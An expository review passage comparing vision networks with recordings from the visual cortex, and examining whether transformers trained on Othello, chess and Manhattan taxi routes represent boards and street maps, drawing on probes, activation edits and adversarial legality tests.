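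In the same study, the networks predicted IT about as well as recordings from V4 did, but not at the same sites. Across sites, the best network's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with V4's, compared with 0.96 between two of the networks. In RSA, the networks matched IT less closely than one half of the IT sites matched the other. Two networks closed this gap after the researchers fitted the networks' features to IT by regression. Fitting can therefore make a network look more like the brain than its unfitted activations do.

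Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, also found that models that categorised images better had representations more like those in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare 37 models with IT in people and monkeys.

*Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Güçlü and van Gerven, 2014) provided evidence that the order of a network's layers matches the order of visual areas in people. The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, and compared each voxel with the layers of one pretrained network. Early layers corresponded to V1, V2 and V3, while deeper layers corresponded to V4 and the lateral occipital cortex, an area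 that responds to objects. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) added timing by also using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of brain activity. In the first 200 milliseconds or so, the brain's responses progressed from simple visual features to categories in roughly the order of the layers.

### Brain-Score and images designed to drive neurons

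These results led Schrimpf and colleagues to introduce Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks, in 2018. The score combines how well a network predicts recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT with how closely its behaviour in object recognition matches that of people. For each brain area, it uses the network layer that fits best, so the total gives little information about how the match changes from layer to layer. The first rankings showed that a network could be better at classifying photographs without being more like the brain.

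Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, tested whether a network could be used to control neural activity in macaque V4. They first fitted the network's activations to the responses of V4 sites. They then adjusted an image's pixels until the fitted model predicted the desired response, and showed the image to the animal. One aim was to push a chosen site beyond the highest rate that natural images had produced. Another was to activate one site while keeping others quiet, including sites that respond to overlapping parts of the visual field. The method didn't always succeed, but it gave them more precise control over V4 than anyone had achieved before.

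This is much stronger evidence than a good score on more photographs, because the designed images looked unlike the natural ones, and a model that had merely found a convenient correlation would probably have failed on them. However, the experiment changed what the animal saw, so it did not show that V4 and the network compute their responses in the same way. DiCarlo largely set that question aside, arguing in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* that the models are useful whether or not anyone understands how they work.

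### What prediction scores leave untested

Bowers and colleagues made the best-known case against the scores in 2022, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. In photographs, properties occur together. An animal shaped like a bear nearly always has a bear's fur, so a network that responded to the fur would predict IT well even if IT responded to the shape. To separate the two, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed, for example by giving the bear the texture of a bicycle tyre. Psychologists have run many such experiments, and Bowers and colleagues argued that networks often fail to reproduce the results.

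*Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) replies that networks change quickly, so current failures may not last, and that a good model of vision should predict and explain responses to arbitrary images. It accepts that models must account for controlled experiments as well as collections of photographs. The two sides therefore disagree more about how discouraging the results are than about what to test. *MindSet* (2024) makes such tests easier by providing a toolbox for running psychological experiments on networks.

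Some later tests support Bowers and colleagues. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) took 5,640 pictures of textures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped" and "woven". For each of 12 networks, they grouped the pictures by correlations between the network's features and checked how well the groups matched the human classes. Networks with higher Brain-Scores did no better (correlation −0.13). With only 12 networks, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but it found no sign of a strong one. *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal cortex* reports that networks also carry information about how fine or coarse the detail in an image is, but not in the pattern found in IT.

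### Untrained networks and the choice of measure

Several studies have reported that networks with random weights match V1 as well as trained ones do, in which case the match cannot come from what the trained networks learned. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) used fMRI data from three people who had each seen 720 images. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a small untrained network scored 0.053 at V1, and the same network scored 0.022 after training. But image brightness alone, a single number per image, scored 0.054. The untrained network's lead also disappeared when the images were as small as those used in training.

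In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026) later traced the untrained network's lead to a shared profile that the analysis left in the response patterns. The profile consists of each voxel's typical level of response across images. An image that drives V1 strongly produces a pattern closer to this profile. If the profile is left in, the dissimilarity between two images then mostly reflects how strongly each drives V1 overall, which depends on contrast. Overall strength dominated the untrained network's table of dissimilarities even more than the trained one's, which made the untrained network look like a better match.

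Subtracting the profile cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second dataset, with eight people, Leutenegger found a lead of 0.116 with the profile left in, but the lead disappeared (−0.009) after the overall strength of response was removed from both tables. In regressions, the trained network was ahead in both datasets. This is a good answer to the claim about untrained networks, but it doesn't make the trained network a good model of V1. A simple measure of brightness and contrast did better than every network in the regressions, and in the second dataset the networks reached only 10 to 15% of a conservative estimate of the noise ceiling.

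Regression can also hide differences between networks, because two networks with the same score can capture different parts of the brain's activity. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who had seen the same 515 images several times. They identified patterns across voxels that recurred reliably, then checked which ones each prediction contained. Predictions from another person's brain recovered nearly all of the most reliable pattern and, on a weighted average, 87% of the top ten. Trained and random networks sometimes predicted the responses with similar accuracy but recovered different patterns.

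Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested the measures on 35 vision networks. They checked whether each measure gave higher similarity scores to pairs of networks with the same design and type of training than to other pairs. With RSA, the two average scores differed by nearly four standard deviations. Linear regression separated these groups less clearly and was worse at telling cortical areas apart. This makes sense because a regression can stretch and mix the activations until they fit. A high regression score shows that the information is available in the network, which is the first and weakest of the four conditions for representation. RSA tests structure more directly, but the work on V1 showed that its results can depend on how researchers prepare the data.

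### Model size, training and images

Most early comparisons used networks that differed in many ways at once, so they could not show what made a network match the brain. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one network, DINOv3, that differed in size, amount of training and type of training image. DINOv3 is a vision transformer that learns without labels. It divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The team compared these versions with fMRI recordings from eight people and MEG recordings from four.

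All three factors mattered:

| Factor | Comparison | Effect on the match with fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Before and after full training | Average correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Size | 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters | 0.096 for the smaller model, 0.107 for the larger |
| Images | Everyday photographs, satellite images and microscope images of cells, 10 million of each | Highest for everyday photographs |

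The correlations are low partly because they average over many voxels; the best voxel reached 0.45. Training had a much larger effect than size, at least over this range. Larger models gained most in areas far from V1. Even training on satellite or cell images improved the match, so part of the match comes from visual patterns that very different images share. The network reached half its final score after only 2% of its training. It matched V1 and V2 early and the prefrontal cortex much later.

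The result also qualifies Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's conclusion. The unsupervised models available in 2014 matched IT poorly, but a network trained on unlabelled images can evidently learn representations that predict responses in the visual cortex.

### Does layer order follow cortical order?

Raugel and colleagues found that brain areas farther from V1 tended to match deeper layers of DINOv3. The correlation was 0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. The true relationship may be closer, because straight-line distance from V1 is a crude measure of an area's place in the hierarchy. The correlation with timing was much stronger, at 0.96 between a layer's depth and the moment when it best predicted the MEG signal.

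This order depends on training. At the start of training, DINOv3's order was reversed, with its deepest layers matching the earliest responses. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* found a similar effect in monkeys. For most trained networks, the layer that best predicted V4 was deeper than the one that best predicted V1. The same layer best predicted both areas for an untrained network of the same design and for a few networks trained on tasks such as detecting edges.

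The deepest layers of a network do not always predict brain activity well. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight networks with electroencephalography (EEG) recordings from the scalps of ten people. In convolutional networks, the early layers predicted the signal best and the later layers did worse. This was also true of CORnet-S, whose layers are named after visual areas. Its "IT" layer did no better than the deepest layers of the others. The two transformers matched the signal well throughout, as long as the researchers kept the activations for each image patch separate. However, EEG mixes signals from many areas, so a layer that predicts it poorly could still be a good match for IT.

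Similar representations in a network and the brain don't imply that the two learn in the same way. Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the last layer to calculate how each weight should change. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, looked for traces of these backward signals in fMRI and MEG recordings. The signals predicted some brain activity, especially in higher visual areas. But if the brain used backpropagation, signals from deep layers should appear before those from early layers, and instead they all peaked at the same time.

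A network may not need a hierarchy to predict activity in the visual cortex. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (*Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, 2023) trained networks directly on fMRI responses from V1 to V4 instead of on a visual task. A network that had to predict all four areas through a single chain of layers developed a hierarchy. When each area had its own branch, the network predicted the responses accurately without developing a hierarchy, although its design allowed one.

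## Board positions in models trained on game moves

Board games let researchers check a network's representations against the true board, whereas comparisons between a network and the brain have no independent account of what either one represents. Researchers can train a transformer only on lists of moves, without any picture or description of the board, and use a short program to work out the true board after every move. They can then label every square exactly, count illegal moves, and test whether editing the activations makes the model play moves that are legal on a different board.

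In an early study from 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess moves. Its predictions suggested that it was tracking the pieces, but the researchers didn't investigate how it represented them.

### Othello from lists of moves

Two players play Othello on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. All the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose C3 is black, D3 and E3 are white, and F3 is empty. If Black plays F3, both white discs turn black. The model receives only the token "F3", which doesn't specify the colour of the new disc or which squares changed.

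Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000 championship games. The researchers tested whether each model's top prediction was legal in games outside the training data, and trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest probe error at any layer:

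| Network | Illegal top predictions | Error of linear probe | Error of two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The comparison with an untrained network is important because a two-layer probe can do some computation of its own. The probe could not recover the board position from the untrained network's activations, so training must have added something that the probe could use.

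Memorised games cannot explain the low rate of illegal moves. Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, yet only 0.02% of the model's top predictions were illegal on the ordinary test games.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses its representation of the board by editing that representation. To change a white disc to black, for example, they adjusted the activations at the latest move in small steps until the two-layer probe classified the square as black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because the model would otherwise restore some of the original board. They then compared the *N* legal moves on the edited board with the model's top *N* predictions, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal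 ones it included. The edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 positions that can occur in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach.

The impossible boards provide the better evidence because no training game could have contained them, so the model could not have memorized how play continued. The probe was trained only to read squares, so the information about which moves were legal on the new board must have come from the model itself.

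### Mine and yours

Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model's code for the board was non-linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the code was linear. The model mainly records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), whereas the earlier probes had been trained to detect whether it was black or white.

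A little algebra shows why this matters. Let *s* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and let *m* be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours". If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is *s* × *m*:

| Turn (*s*) | Owner (*m*) | Colour (*s* × *m*) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | mine (+1) | black (+1) |
| Black (+1) | yours (−1) | white (−1) |
| White (−1) | mine (+1) | white (−1) |
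| White (−1) | yours (−1) | black (+1) |

Suppose the activations contain *s* and *m* in separate directions. A linear probe for colour computes *as* + *bm* + *k*, which must be positive in the first and last rows and negative in the middle two. The scores in the first and last rows are *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k*, which add up to 2*k*, so *k* must be positive. The scores in the middle rows also add up to 2*k*, but they must both be negative, so no values of *a*, *b* and *k* work for all four rows.

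A two-layer probe can compute the product, which equals |*s* + *m*| − 1, because two units that replace negative numbers with zero can produce the absolute value. A linear probe for "mine" needs only *m*.

The results fit this account closely. In Nanda and colleagues' tests, linear probes for black, white and empty reached about 75% accuracy. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 76%, because about 53% of squares are empty. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%, slightly better than the two-layer probes for colour.

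The code also suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when it refers to "my" discs and "yours", so the model needs one set of rules instead of two. The drawback is that a disc's label changes after each turn unless the move flipped the disc. A person who thinks of the discs as black and white would be unlikely to try this code first. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose labels the network doesn't use.

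Knowing how the model encoded the board made that encoding much simpler to edit. To switch a disc to the other player, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one probe direction to the residual stream at each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same result as Li and colleagues' step-by-step adjustments.

The linear code also helped researchers trace how the model computes the board state. Empty squares are easy to identify, since a square stays occupied once somebody has played there. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about earlier moves to the current position, and after this step alone a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9% of the time. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. By the middle layers, the activations also contain a feature for the discs that the latest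 move flipped. Subtracting this feature for one flipped disc shifted the model's predictions towards those for a board where the disc had not flipped, though less reliably than editing the feature for the disc's owner.

Later work found that the linear directions share structure. A full set of probes has three directions for each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, recovered these directions from a smaller set of parts: a vector for each square, a vector for each of the three states, and a matrix that combines them. The directions for "C4 is mine" and "C4 is yours" therefore share a square vector, and the directions for "C4 is mine" and "D5 is mine" share a state vector. The geometry of these parts also follows the layout of the board.

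Othello-GPT is tiny and began with random parameters, so findings about it might not apply to ordinary language models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven models on Othello, from GPT-2 to the much larger Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. It reports that they learned similar board features, which could be matched to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. This makes it less likely that the board representation is peculiar to one small network. But similar features don't show that every model uses the board to choose its moves, so the editing experiments remain important.

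### Chess and the skill of the players

Random games are unusually helpful training data because they cover the rules so widely. Nanda and colleagues' methods worked poorly on the Othello model trained on human games, which raised the possibility that models learn a good representation of the board only from enormous artificial datasets. Karvonen suspected that the human dataset was too small, and in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) trained models on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The models read the games one character at a time in ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3".

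The larger model had 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. By the tenth turn, each of 100 sampled games differed from every game in the training data, so the model was not replaying games from memory. Linear probes assigned each square to one of 13 classes (empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player) with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% on an untrained network.

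To test whether the model used this board, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the model's activations. The list of moves in the prompt stayed the same. Without the edit, only 41% of the model's moves would have been legal on a board that lacked the piece, mostly because the model often moved that piece. With the edit, 92% were. However, removing one pawn also had the side effect of making the probe's readings of other pawns less distinct.

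Unlike random games, human games involve players of different strengths, so a model can predict moves better if it estimates how good the players are. Karvonen trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

Karvonen then averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering vector. In normal games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, adding the vector raised the model's win rate from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. Adding the vector helped much more when each game began with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

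The skill probe suggests a reason, since it classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as the work of weak players. The model apparently continued these games as a weak player would, although it was capable of better moves. Its activations thus contain information about the people producing the text as well as about the board, and both kinds of information affect its predictions.

### How well chess edits work

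Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated the piece-removal test on a larger scale, using a 12-layer model they trained on 94 million Lichess games. The unedited model gave 41% of its probability to moves that were legal with the piece removed. Edits with linear probes raised this to about 89%. Edits with random vectors of the same length left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time.

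Edits based on sparse autoencoder features worked badly, leaving the figure at about 41%, barely better than no edit. Davis and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder learns whatever features make reconstruction easy, and these need not correspond to chess pieces on squares. A linear probe has the advantage that researchers specify exactly what it should detect.

Probes read the board most accurately around layers 7 and 8, at about 95%, while edits to the model's representation of the board worked best between layers 3 and 7 and became less effective after that. An edit fails if it comes before the model has computed the board or after the model has used it to choose a move. Edits also failed more often for black queens on White's back row, where black pawns are promoted. Promotions are rare, and most of the model's own illegal moves came just after a promotion.

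Davis and colleagues also compared different move sequences that lead to the same position. The model's activations for these sequences were more alike than those for unrelated sequences, and increasingly so in deeper layers. This would be expected if the model tracks positions, but such sequences usually contain many of the same moves in a different order, so some of the similarity could come from the moves themselves.

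### A board built from local rules

A critic could accept that Othello-GPT represents the board and still doubt that it has learned how the game works. It may instead have learned many rules about particular squares, each of which works most of the time. An Othello program would need only one rule for flipping discs, which it could apply anywhere on the board.

There is good evidence for such local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that an earlier study found in an early layer. If A4 was the latest move and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the model towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. The rule is crude because it doesn't depend on who owned the discs on B4 and C4. When it is wrong, other parts of the network have to correct it.

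Singh and colleagues looked for more such rules by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from a few yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether C0 is empty, D1 is "yours" and E2 is "mine". These trees explained at least 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees' predictions, the model still predicted legal moves accurately.

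They also switched off the neurons linked to one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a certain diagonal. For squares outside the central 16, this cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When the move was legal because of a different pattern, switching off the same neurons did so in only 0.76% of cases. The neurons have the effect their rules suggest, but the model can usually reach the same answer in other ways.

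Some of these may be more general. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees would miss the "flip" circuits that another researcher found, which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* examines this part of the computation in detail.

A collection of local rules also suits a transformer. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't compute the board after 40 moves by updating it one move at a time, as a simple program would. It has to work out much of the board in parallel, and one way to do that is to use rules that are individually unreliable but correct one another.

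Local rules that fill in the board don't count against the claim that the model represents it, because later layers still use the result and editing one square still changes the moves that depend on it. The rules do count against the stronger claim that the model has found the compact procedure a programmer would write. They also make the model more likely to fail on unusual positions where several rules go wrong together.

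Rules that predict moves directly from the move list are a more serious problem because they bypass the board. Nanda and colleagues found signs of such rules in the second half of the game, when the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, the model may be able to guess which are legal without knowing every disc's owner. Editing the model's board in late positions still cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to use both the board and such rules.

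*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) suggests that when a network fits the definition of a world model only approximately, the world model explains part of its behaviour and other heuristics may explain the rest. In Othello-GPT, the board representation explains a large part, since edits to it control most of the model's predictions.

The shortcuts may make the model less accurate late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, which stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58. Nanda and colleagues' board probes also became less accurate towards the end, although this doesn't establish which problem causes the other. The activations also contain information about why a move is illegal, since Cao and colleagues' linear probes could distinguish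 between playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc, and making a move that only the opponent could make.

### Sequences that force illegal moves

A model can make almost no mistakes in typical games and still have learned the rules badly, because typical games leave most positions untested. Vafa and colleagues showed this for the Othello model trained on championship games. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, the model sometimes accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The model trained on random games did not have these problems.

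In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for failures more aggressively. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal sequence. To disprove soundness, they let an adversary play White against the model. On each turn, the adversary plays the legal move that leads the model to give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The adversary never breaks the rules, so any illegal move is the model's mistake.

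None of the 24 chess models tested was sound. Models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test games. But the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of its games against a model trained on 10 million random games. When White played random legal moves instead, the same model made an illegal move in 67% of games.

The adversary beat a model trained on 16 million human games much less often, in fewer than 40% of games, when play began with openings from the training data. The model's preference for good moves also tended to keep these games in familiar positions. When Balogh and Jelasity started from positions reached by 60 random moves, the adversary's success rate rose to 86%, so training on human games had not taught the model to handle unfamiliar positions.

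Many models also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence that the models don't rely on an abstract board, since the rules don't change with the length of the game. But the cause may be simpler. Models of this type learn a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and the vectors for positions beyond the longest training game are never trained. A model that tracked the board perfectly could fail for this reason alone.

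Balogh and Jelasity tried a second adversary, which chose moves that would make the board probe misread the board. If the model's moves depended on the board that the probe reads, this attack should have worked well. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded 54% of the time, less often than random play did. Only 14% of the model's illegal moves under this attack would have been legal on the board that the probe read. So in most failures, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the model's move.

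Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes extract have little or no causal role in most of the models. This seems to conflict with the successful edits by Karvonen and by Davis and colleagues, but the probes were in different places. Balogh and Jelasity read the board only from the last layer, after which a single matrix turns the activations into predictions. Davis and colleagues found that edits work best in earlier layers. The board may still be readable in the last layer because it is left over from a computation the model has already finished.

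They also found that the changes to the last layer that would most improve the board reading were almost at right angles to those that would most improve the move prediction. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles too.

The illegal moves are a harder problem for the claim that the model represents the board. By the fourth condition for representation, a model's errors about the board should help to explain its mistakes, but most of these moves occurred even though the board position read from the model correctly ruled them out. The most likely weakness is in the steps from board to move, where a model can apply the wrong rule to the right position. Beckmann and colleagues' work on taxi routes concerns a similar case, in which a model has a good map but uses it badly.

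## A street map in a model trained on taxi routes

Researchers have disagreed about whether a model trained on taxi routes learned the street map of Manhattan. In 2024, one team concluded from the model's outputs that it had not. In 2026, another team found an accurate map in the model's activations. Both results can be correct, because a model can encode a map without using it reliably. A model may also do well at the task it learned in training but fail to apply the same knowledge to a new one.

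### Legal turns and false streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides to generate routes through Manhattan. Each route is a list of tokens: the starting intersection, the destination, turns such as "N" or "SW", and a token that ends the ride. The team trained one transformer on shortest paths, another on shortest paths computed after randomly changing the length of each street, and a third on random walks through the city. The models never received the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments.

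All three models did well on the usual tests. Nearly all of their predicted turns were legal, and 96 to 99% of their routes between new pairs of intersections were valid from start to finish. A linear probe correctly identified the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argued that legal moves are weak evidence that a model has a map. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because a column is rarely full. Two boards may differ only in which moves are legal much later in the game, so a test that can tell them apart has to check more than the next move.

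Their compression test does this with two routes of equal length that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same directions are legal after both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first route and checked whether it gave every token in them a probability above 1% after the second. A pair failed if any token missed that threshold. The random-walk model passed about half the time, and the other two passed 10% of the time or less. A companion test checked whether the models distinguished between routes that ended in different situations. The random-walk model nearly always did, but the other two usually failed.

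The team reconstructed the street map implied by each model's outputs, using 6,400 of its routes. A program placed every intersection at its true location and followed the routes turn by turn, drawing real streets wherever they fit. When the model turned where no street exists, the program added a false one. It chose the false street that let it follow the longest run of later turns, within limits on the street's length and on the number of streets at an intersection. The random-walk model's map was full of streets that pointed the wrong way or passed over others.

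A model with a good map might still make occasional mistakes, so the researchers also took correct routes and randomly changed enough turns to match the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

The detour test measured the practical consequences. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The destination always remained reachable, so a driver with a map could find another route. With detours at 75% of steps, the random-walk model completed only 51% of rides. Detours disrupted the shortest-path model far more. It completed 66% of rides with detours at 1% of steps, and 6% with detours at 10% of steps.

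### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk model, which has the same design as GPT-2 XL. They used a difference of means to find a direction for each intersection, called an intersection feature. On new rides, they identified the taxi's location 99.7% of the time by comparing the activations at layer 18 with the average for each intersection.

They then tested whether the model uses these features. Suppose a taxi is at intersection X, directly south of its destination, and another intersection, T, is directly west of the destination. The correct turn is "N" from X but "E" from T. The researchers subtracted the feature for X at layer 11 and added the feature for T, leaving the prompt unchanged. In 200 such cases, the model chose the correct turn for T 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and only 8% of the time when they used the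 features of random intersections. Edits using vectors from a probe worked at most 59% of the time, although the probe identified locations almost as accurately as the features did.

A map must also contain the streets that connect its intersections. The features encode which turns are legal. Applying the logit lens to them at layer 31 recovered the exact set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. To test whether the model also encodes where each street leads, the researchers used street steering. They added one intersection's feature to a short prompt that didn't match any particular ride, supplied a turn, and measured which of 4,516 intersection features grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. On ordinary rides, linear probes identified the next intersection with 89.2% accuracy, even from starting intersections left out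 of the probes' training.

A low score on the steering test is only weak evidence that a model doesn't encode the streets. In a smaller model, the scores fell late in training while the probes' accuracy and the model's navigation improved. A high score is still good evidence that a model encodes the streets.

The model tracks the taxi using its recent positions rather than recalculating its location from the full list of turns. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the position information from earlier tokens cut the accuracy of reading the current location from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping this information for the last six positions raised accuracy to 91.7%. Erasing information about the earlier turns left accuracy at 99.0%.

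To reach a destination, the model also needs to choose among the legal turns. It does this with what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a plane in activation space in which the angle gives the direction of the destination. They sorted rides into 16 groups by this direction and calculated two axes:

*v*₁ = the sum, over groups, of cos(θ) · μ, and *v*₂ = the sum, over groups, of sin(θ) · μ,

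where θ is the group's direction and μ is its average activation, measured relative to the overall average. The dot products of a new activation with the two axes give a point in the plane, and the angle of that point gives the predicted direction. The median error was 18.1 degrees.

Setting the compass to a chosen direction at every step sent the taxi roughly that way. When the plane was removed, at least 99.5% of turns were still legal, but the share of rides reaching destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane left that share at 94%. The model therefore relies on separate mechanisms for staying on the streets and for heading towards its destination.

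The intersection features are in superposition, with 90% of their variation in 244 of the 1,600 dimensions. They are also grouped by which turns are legal. When Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal turns, 91% of the features were closest to the average of their own group. Two intersections at opposite ends of Manhattan can have similar features if the same turns are legal at both. The researchers call this arrangement affordance packing. It makes some confusions harmless, because a turn that is legal at one intersection is also legal at the other.

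### How the model loses its place

The routes used for the map reconstruction were unusually difficult. They typically started 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training. The model's routes also wander, like the random walks it was trained on, so the taxi can still be far from its destination late in a ride. States with at least 60 moves taken and at least 20 remaining made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of these harder ones, but accounted for 57% of the illegal turns.

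The signal for the taxi's true intersection weakens in such states. Beckmann and colleagues measured this signal by subtracting the overall average activation from the activation, then taking the dot product of the result with the true intersection's feature, scaled to length one. Readings on the other intersection features also become noisier as a ride gets longer.

This example uses the median values for one common kind of failure. Late in a long ride, the signal for the true intersection, T, has fallen to 244. The feature for another intersection, L, has a cosine of 0.38 with T's feature, so T's signal alone gives L a reading of 0.38 × 244, or about 93. Interference adds another 151 or more, and L becomes the strongest feature. The later layers then make turns that are legal at L more likely, but the two intersections share only about a third of their legal turns. If a street runs west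 from L but not from T, the model may output "W" and make the route invalid.

A stronger signal makes this much less likely. If the signal for T were 509, the level the researchers used in their repairs, interference would have to add about 316 to make L the strongest feature. In failures of this kind, raising the signal to 509 removed 56% of the probability the model gave to illegal turns, while clearing the interference removed 80%.

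About 25% of illegal turns on the harder rides came from such confusions. In another 24%, the feature for the true intersection was still the strongest, but weaker features for other intersections together pushed the model toward an illegal turn. In 29%, the signal was so weak that the strongest feature had almost nothing in common with the true one. Another 16% occurred when a feature that promotes stopping was also active, usually late in a ride when the destination was still far away.

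Many slips are harmless. In a typical one, the signal is stronger, at 360, and the two intersections' features have a cosine of 0.65. The same turns are usually legal at both intersections, so the taxi stays on the streets, and the model can use its record of recent positions to correct itself. On the harder rides, the model's strongest feature was for the wrong intersection at 1.5% of steps, and the model recovered within five moves about two-thirds of the time.

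As a broader repair, the researchers added the true intersection's feature after every move:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides completed despite forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Pairs of routes that pass the compression test | 52.4% | 69.1% |

This is good evidence that the later layers can use the map when the position signal is strong. But the researchers had to supply the correct position, and more than a quarter of rides with detours still failed. The repair may have been too weak to fully correct the model's representation of its position, or something else may also be going wrong.

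In 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, the activations at the end of both routes always identified the correct intersection, even though 94 of the pairs failed. When the researchers kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination, the pass rate was 98% for destinations up to four moves away but 17% for those more than 60 away. Most of the compression test failures therefore reflect problems later in the ride rather than an inability to recognise that the two routes had met.

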